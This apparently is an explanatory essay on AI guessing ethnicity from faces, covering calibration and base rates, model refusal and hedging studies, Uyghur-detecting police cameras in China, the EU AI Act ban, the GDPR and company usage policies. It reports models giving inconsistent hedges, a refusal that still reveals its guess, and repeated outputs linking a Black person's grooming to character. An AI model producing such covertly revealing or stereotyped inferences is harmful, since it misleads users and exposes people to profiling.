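The third row resembles a test on a collection with seven equally large groups, which is roughly the design of FairFace. A developer could find in such a test that the label is right 82% of the time and have the program report 82% confidence. In the town, the same label, still reported with 82% confidence, would be right 35% of the time. So calibration on one set of photographs does not carry over to a population with a different mix of people.

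The wording of a hedge can be wrong in the same way. "Probably" means more likely than not, so in the town, "she is probably a member of the group" would usually be false. "She may be" would be true but would give the user very little information. OpenAI's rule for GPT-4o avoided the problem by having the model say that a speaker "sounds like" they have a certain accent, which gives no probability.

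To be right 80% of the time in the town, the program would have to mislabel only about 0.4% of non-members, down from 3%. It could instead take the town's population into account when estimating its confidence. The answer would then depend partly on where someone took the photograph, so the woman at the bus stop might get one label in Beirut and another in Oslo. That would be a sensible way to estimate her background, but the user would need to know that the face was only part of the evidence.

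### Answering only above a threshold

A system can also abstain, giving no label unless its confidence reaches a threshold. Suppose a program is at least 80% confident about 600 of 1,000 photographs, and its best guess is correct for 540 of them. It is less confident about the other 400, and its best guess is correct for 200 of them.

If the system labels all 1,000 people, it makes 260 mistakes, an error rate of 26%. If it labels only the 600 above the threshold, it makes 60 mistakes, an error rate of 10%, and leaves 400 people unlabeled. Raising the threshold would usually reduce the errors further and leave more people unlabeled.

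A threshold catches only errors to which the program assigns low confidence. The program assigned high confidence to the 60 remaining mistakes, so the user gets no warning about them. Similarly, most of the mismatches in the 1996 survey came from interviewers who had no doubt.

Confident errors may also be concentrated in a few groups. A model that classifies most Southeast Asian faces as East Asian may do so with high confidence. A high confidence threshold would then remove many correct but low-confidence answers about other people and keep the wrong ones about Vietnamese people.

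*Who Gets Counted?* (2026) offers some evidence that language models' refusals are informative, although it tested names rather than photographs. In one part of the study, models classified 19,998 North Carolina voters who had reported their own race. The researchers measured coverage, the share of names that got a usable label, and conditional accuracy, the share of those labels that were correct. Every rewording of the prompt that reduced refusals also reduced conditional accuracy, most likely because the models had been refusing the harder names, so pushing them to answer added mostly poor guesses.

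The same study shows how the choice of categories can create apparent refusals. It scored only four categories and counted any other answer, most often "Middle Eastern", as unlabelled. A model could therefore give a sensible answer for a voter with a Lebanese surname and still be recorded as having failed to classify that voter.

### Whether stated confidence means anything

To test calibration, a tester collects many answers with stated confidences, groups those given at about 70%, and checks whether about 70% of them are right, then repeats this at other confidence levels. For ethnicity, the tester would also have to decide whose answer counts as right and check each group separately, because a program can be well calibrated overall but overconfident in its answers about Latino people.

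A percentage in a chatbot's reply also needs more scrutiny than a classifier's score. A classifier calculates its score from the image, but a chatbot writes "70%" the same way it writes any other words, and the number may not match how often such answers are correct.

One alternative is to ask a model the same question several times and measure confidence by how often its answers agree, but a model can repeat the same mistake. *Who Gets Counted?* reran 200 names and found that Claude Haiku 4.5 gave the same label every time and Gemini 2.5 Flash did for 99.5% of them, though neither model was always right.

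An audit by Liao and colleagues flagged 142 cases in which a model's answers were unusually uniform and differed from those of the other models. In 96% of these cases, all ten answers had the same meaning, so a confidence measure based on repetition would have rated the model fully confident. Some of the repeated answers were refusals, but others linked a Black person's grooming or skin tone to their character, or inferred a Middle Eastern person's cultural background from appearance.

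None of these studies directly tests whether models are calibrated when they guess ethnicity from a photograph. Liao and Luo and their co-workers studied which questions models answered and what the answers contained, and the North Carolina test used names rather than photographs. Users have no good reason to read "70% likely to be Middle Eastern" as a 70% chance unless a developer publishes a calibration test on photographs like theirs.

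### Whether the hedge reaches the reader

Users can easily remove hedges by telling a model to choose one label. *A Proxy-Based Method for Measuring Racial Disparities in Text-to-Image Generators* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to label the apparent race of people in generated images, and told it to choose "EXACTLY ONE" of White, Black, Asian, Hispanic/Latino and Other. In a comparison of 300 of these labels with those of two people, Gemini tended to label as Hispanic some faces that the people had labelled White, but a single label does not show that uncertainty.

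Even without such instructions, models hedge inconsistently. When Luo and colleagues asked GPT-4V for the gender of a child in a picture, it replied that the child could be a girl, judging by hairstyle and facial features, but that appearance is not always a reliable guide. In most cases, it answered male or female without a caveat. A user who sees a caveat on one answer and none on the next may reasonably conclude that the second is certain.

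A hedged answer can also reveal the guess it is meant to withhold. Datta and colleagues collected one reply which stated that nobody can determine sexual orientation from pictures, but also that one of the two people had "some features often associated with the LGBTQ community". The reply counted as a refusal, even though readers could tell which person the model had picked.

Readers who see a hedged label might trust it less, or they might remember "Middle Eastern" and forget "possibly". The studies of refusals and labels described here examined what models write, so they can't settle this for ethnicity. Facebook's users found numerical confidence in image descriptions hard to interpret, which gives some reason to doubt that readers take hedges as intended. A researcher could test this by giving some people a hedged description and others a flat one, then asking both groups a few days later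 how they would describe the person.

Forgetting the hedge does the most damage when the group is small. A user in the town of 10,000 who remembers only the label will be wrong about a stranger's ethnicity roughly two times in three.

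## Who asks, for what purpose, and what the rules allow

An ethnicity label can help a blind person picture a friend, but it can also help police find people to detain. Lawmakers and companies can therefore restrict the inference itself or only some of its uses. A rule that restricts only uses would have to prevent the kind seen in China, the gravest known.

### Cameras that flag Uyghurs

Uyghurs are a mostly Muslim people whose homeland is Xinjiang, in north-west China, where the government has detained very large numbers of them since 2017. In April 2019 The New York Times reported that police elsewhere in China were using face recognition to identify them. In one month, a police system in Sanmenxia, a city in central China, checked about 500,000 times whether people were Uyghur. CloudWalk, a Chinese company, advertised software that would alert police if six Uyghurs appeared within 20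 days in a neighbourhood where only one had lived.

IPVM, a US research group that covers the surveillance industry, found much of the later evidence in the companies' own documents. In November 2019 it reported that Hikvision, one of the world's largest camera makers, was advertising a camera in China that could tell Uyghurs from Han Chinese with at least 90% accuracy. Hikvision took the page down after IPVM asked about it. In December 2020 IPVM and The Washington Post described a 2018 Huawei document about a test of face recognition software from Megvii, another Chinese company. The functions that passed included a "Uyghur alarm". Huawei confirmed the document was genuine but said this was only a test. Megvii said it did not design its systems to target ethnic groups. IPVM and The New York Times reported on Alibaba the same month. Alibaba said it was dismayed that its cloud business had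 developed ethnicity tags, and it said no customer had used them.

In these replies, the companies don't deny that somebody built or tested the function. They dispute how far it got. Their documents are weaker evidence on that point than the Sanmenxia records, which show police running such a system. In 2023, IPVM reported that Dahua, a Chinese rival of Hikvision, was selling cameras in Europe that sorted people by skin colour. Dahua called this a basic feature of a smart security system.

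Better accuracy would make this use more harmful. Suppose 50 of every 10,000 people in a city are Uyghur, and a camera classifies 90% of Uyghurs and 90% of everyone else correctly. It would flag 45 Uyghurs and 995 other people, so only about one alert in 23 would be right, and police would waste most of their time on false alerts. At 99.9% accuracy, it would flag all 50 Uyghurs and about 10 other people. Five alerts in six would then be right, and it would be practical for police to stop everyone the camera flagged.

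A rule that allowed the inference but banned persecution would do little here, because the government that would have to enforce it also runs the cameras. That is the best argument for restricting the inference itself, at least in products built to make it. The argument is much weaker for a chatbot that answers one question about one photograph.

### How the EU ban works

The European Union's AI Act restricts inferring ethnicity from images. Since 2 February 2025, Article 5(1)(g) has banned certain systems for biometric categorisation, which means assigning people to categories based on biometric data such as facial features. Companies that break the ban risk a fine of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

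The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) break the ban into five conditions, all of which must hold:

- Somebody places an AI system on the EU market, puts it into service for this specific purpose, or uses it.
- The system is a biometric categorisation system.
- It categorises people individually.
- It does so on the basis of their biometric data.
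- Its aim is to infer at least one listed trait: race, religious or philosophical beliefs, political opinions, membership of a trade union, sexual orientation or sex life.

The ban does not depend on a system's accuracy. The Commission's examples of banned systems include one that "claims to be capable" of deducing a person's race from their voice. A seller therefore can't avoid the ban by showing that the product works well, or by admitting that it doesn't work at all. Stark and Hutson had called for a law that applies regardless of accuracy.

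The Act defines a biometric categorisation system as one "for the purpose of" assigning people to categories, and the Commission adds that the ban covers only systems whose objective is to infer a listed trait. In the Commission's view, the ban does not cover systems that sort people by skin or eye colour. It also does not cover categorisation by clothes or accessories such as headscarves, because these are not biometric data.

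The allowance for skin colour makes sense for a dermatologist or for someone testing whether a camera works on dark skin. It also seems to allow cameras like Dahua's, which sort passers-by into a few skin colours that many buyers would read as races. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, warns that designers could exploit this kind of gap by avoiding explicit inference of a sensitive trait while still producing much the same result. A regulator could argue that a camera's real objective was to infer race, but would have to prove it.

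### Counting people by ethnicity

The ban does not apply when a system categorises a whole group "without looking at the individual". Readers could easily conclude that a shop may use cameras to count its customers by ethnicity as long as it keeps only the totals. The Future of Privacy Forum encourages this reading by listing "attribute estimation", the trade's name for guessing age, gender or ethnicity from someone's body or face, as an example of group-level analysis that falls outside the ban.

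The Commission, by contrast, treats attribute estimation as *individual* categorisation, and its guidelines list systems that "count demographics", including ethnicity, as examples. This is the better reading, since a camera that reports 12 Middle Eastern customers has first labelled 12 people. The Commission also notes that people can be categorised for purely statistical reasons without being identified, and that these systems break the ban only if they also meet its other conditions.

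One of those conditions may not cover ethnicity. Article 5(1)(g) lists "race", while the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, protects data revealing "racial or ethnic origin". A company might argue that its system infers only ethnicity, and that lawmakers would have written "ethnic origin" if they had meant to include it. This argument has some force because courts tend to read bans with heavy fines narrowly. But the Commission explains the ban by the harm done when a business refuses someone a service because it considers them to be of a certain race, and a business that turned away "Middle Eastern" customers would be doing that. The Commission's example of attribute estimation mentions ethnicity but does not settle whether ethnicity counts as race.

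The Act would still apply to the company if it won the argument. Systems that the ban does not cover are "high-risk" if they categorise people by characteristics the GDPR protects, and such systems must meet requirements on matters such as data quality and documentation.

### The exemptions

Anyone may label or filter lawfully acquired biometric datasets, such as collections of images. The Commission reasons that developers may need to know which groups a dataset contains in order to balance it. Its example is labelling data so that a recruitment program doesn't give members of an ethnic group a lower chance of an interview.

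A second exemption covers features that are both ancillary to another commercial service and strictly necessary for objective technical reasons. A filter that lets shoppers preview a product on their own faces can qualify, because it works only as part of the shop. The exemption does not cover a social network that guesses users' politics from their photographs to sell targeted advertising, because advertising does not technically require the guess.

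The exemption for police is the least clear. The article ends by exempting "categorising of biometric data in the area of law enforcement", which a police force could read as permission to sort people by race. The Commission reads this as part of the exemption for datasets. Its examples concern police who sort images of suspected child abuse by features such as eye colour or scars to identify victims. On that reading, a camera that raised an alarm whenever a member of a minority walked past would still be banned. A separate EU law on police data also prohibits profiling that leads to discrimination on grounds such as race or ethnic origin. But the AI Act does not apply to systems used only for national security, and a government that wanted such an alarm would probably say it was for national security.

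The Commission's guidelines do not bind anyone. The final word belongs to the EU's Court of Justice.

### The GDPR and inferred ethnicity

The GDPR prohibits processing data that reveals racial or ethnic origin unless an exception applies, such as the person's explicit consent. A photograph alone does not usually fall under this rule, although nearly every portrait gives some hint of ethnicity, but an ethnicity label derived from the photograph does. In a 2023 case involving Meta, the Court of Justice held that processing which allows such information to be revealed counts as processing sensitive data, whether or not the information is correct. The rule therefore covers a guess that someone is Roma even if the guess is wrong.

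The GDPR would allow a program to guess someone's ethnicity if she explicitly agreed, but Article 5(1)(g) of the AI Act contains no exception for consent. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that the Act also includes a provision that it does not affect the GDPR. The Forum calls for guidance on processing that the GDPR permits and the Act prohibits. The Commission holds that the Act narrows what the GDPR would otherwise allow.

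The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended the AI Act but left its ban on inferring race unchanged. It added bans on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The amendments took effect on 27 July, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a page from AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

The package also helps auditors. Previously the Act let only providers of high-risk systems process sensitive data to find and correct bias. A new Article 4a extends this permission to providers and deployers (organisations that use AI systems professionally) of any AI system or model. They must show that the processing is strictly necessary and that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also use measures such as pseudonymisation, keep the data from other parties,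 and delete it once they have corrected the bias or its retention period ends.

Not every audit would meet these conditions. Airbnb sends guests' photographs to an outside partner for labelling, which the rule against giving other parties access might forbid. The same rule could prevent Girrbach and colleagues from sharing race labels with approved researchers, as they do now. Article 4a also concerns bias in AI systems, so it would not cover an audit of prejudice among human hosts.

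### Three uses under the EU rules

The user who asks a chatbot about the woman at the bus stop breaks no rule in the Act, because it does not regulate people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. The company that offers the chatbot could be breaking one. The chatbot would be categorising one individual from her face, and if it answers "Middle Eastern" it is arguably inferring her race. It is much less certain that the chatbot is a biometric categorisation system, because its purpose is to answer questions of every kind.

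The 2026 amendments make this harder to predict. For sexual images, lawmakers specified that a company is liable if they are a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible output of its system and it lacks adequate safeguards, even if it never intended that use. They wrote no such test for inferring race. A company could therefore argue that the ban on inferring race covers only systems intended for that purpose, while a regulator could argue that the Act's bans apply to general-purpose systems too, and that the new test only clarifies how they apply to one kind of harm.

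Careful wording may not help the company. "Many people would take her for Middle Eastern" is a claim about observers, but the harm the Commission describes comes from how a business perceives someone's race. A description such as "olive skin and dark hair" is much safer because it names only physical traits. An employer who uploaded applicants' photographs and asked for each person's race would be in a far worse position than the curious private user, because the employer would be using the system professionally and solely to infer race.

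The same uncertainty applies to tools that describe images for blind people, and the Act gives them no special treatment. By contrast, its ban on inferring emotions covers only workplaces and schools and has a medical exception, under which the Commission would allow tools that improve accessibility for blind people. The ban on inferring race has neither limit. The exemption for ancillary features probably doesn't help, since an app can describe a photograph without naming anyone's race. A blind woman who asks what ethnicity strangers would assume from her own selfie consents to the inference, but Article 5(1)(g) has no exception for consent. A court might well find that the ban doesn't cover her request, since the law is meant to protect people from unwanted labels.

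A bias audit of an image collection has the strongest legal position because of the exemption for datasets. The main uncertainty is whether the images were collected "lawfully", as the exemption requires. Developers who copied hundreds of millions of pictures from the web, as in LAION-400M, may not have had a lawful basis under the GDPR for collecting all of them, in which case the exemption would not apply. Sony's benchmark, built from images of paid, consenting participants, would be much safer legally, although Sony forbids inferring their race.

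| Use | Fairly clear | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot answers one private user | The user is outside the Act; describing skin and hair colour is outside the ban | Whether a chatbot that names a race on request is a biometric categorisation system |
| An app describes people to blind users | Same as for the chatbot; the ban has no accessibility exception | Whether the ban applies, even when the user asks about herself |
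| An auditor labels an image collection by race | Exempt from the ban if the images were lawfully acquired | Whether images copied from the web qualify |
| A shop camera counts customers by ethnicity | The Commission regards this as categorising individuals | Whether inferring "ethnicity" is inferring "race" |

### What the companies' rules cover

AI companies write usage policies that tell customers what they may do with a product, and separate documents describing how they want the model to behave. OpenAI draws this distinction between its usage policies and its Model Spec in *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026). A ban on selling a race-sorting camera app built on a chatbot belongs in a usage policy, while guidance on whether the chatbot should answer a question about the woman at the bus stop belongs in a document on model behavior.

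Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has the clearest rule about customers. Its *Usage Policy* forbids them to make its models part of a "biometric categorization system" that infers people's race from their biometric data. The other traits it lists match those in the EU ban almost word for word. Like the EU ban, the rule names race but not ethnicity, although Anthropic separately forbids discrimination on grounds that include both. A third-party tracker, ConductAtlas' *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, dates the current version to 12 November 2026.

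Anthropic is more permissive than the EU on some points. It allows analysis that individuals have agreed to, such as by opting in to it in a consumer app, so a blind user's question about her own selfie seems to be fine. It also allows "aggregated or anonymized analysis", provided nobody uses it for a purpose the section prohibits. This leaves it unclear whether an auditor may add up race labels, since that requires categorising people by race first. Anthropic may also agree different restrictions with some government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate.

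The policy applies to everyone who uses Claude, including private individuals. But a single question about a photograph is hardly a "system", and the policy does not cover how Claude itself should reply. A user whom Claude refuses can't tell from the policy whether the refusal follows a rule.

OpenAI's usage policies of October 2025 also forbid customers from classifying individuals based on biometric data, including to infer sensitive attributes. This rule is broader than Anthropic's because it isn't limited to a fixed list of traits, but it leaves customers to decide whether ethnicity is a sensitive attribute. Ethnicity almost certainly counts as one, since OpenAI's 2023 rules for images listed race as a sensitive trait.

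The 27 October version of OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) sets limits on the model's behaviour that no user can lift. Nobody may use the models for "persecution or mass surveillance", and OpenAI promises not to allow their use for "targeted or scaled exclusion". These limits would cover a Uyghur alarm, but they are too general to settle whether the model may guess ethnicity from one photograph for a curious user. Under another rule, the model should comply with limited requests to analyse or classify content that the user supplies, even when the result would normally be restricted. How this rule applies to faces is uncertain, because its examples concern text and the model must not add anything that the user's material doesn't contain, which a guess at ethnicity would do.

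OpenAI has since revised the document twice, in December 2025 and August 2026. The main changes listed in its *Model Release Notes* concern teenagers, false premises in users' questions, and clarity about what the model can and can't do. None of the listed changes mentions race or images. OpenAI's detailed instructions on refusing and hedging, published in 2023 and 2024, were for GPT-4V and GPT-4o. It withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

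Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy* (December 2024) is more general. It forbids using people's personal data or biometrics without legally required consent, and tracking or monitoring people without their consent. It does not specifically mention inferring race or ethnicity, so a customer in the EU would have to work out from the AI Act and the GDPR whether a particular use was allowed. In a country whose law requires no consent, the rule on personal data and biometrics would add little protection for the person in the photograph.
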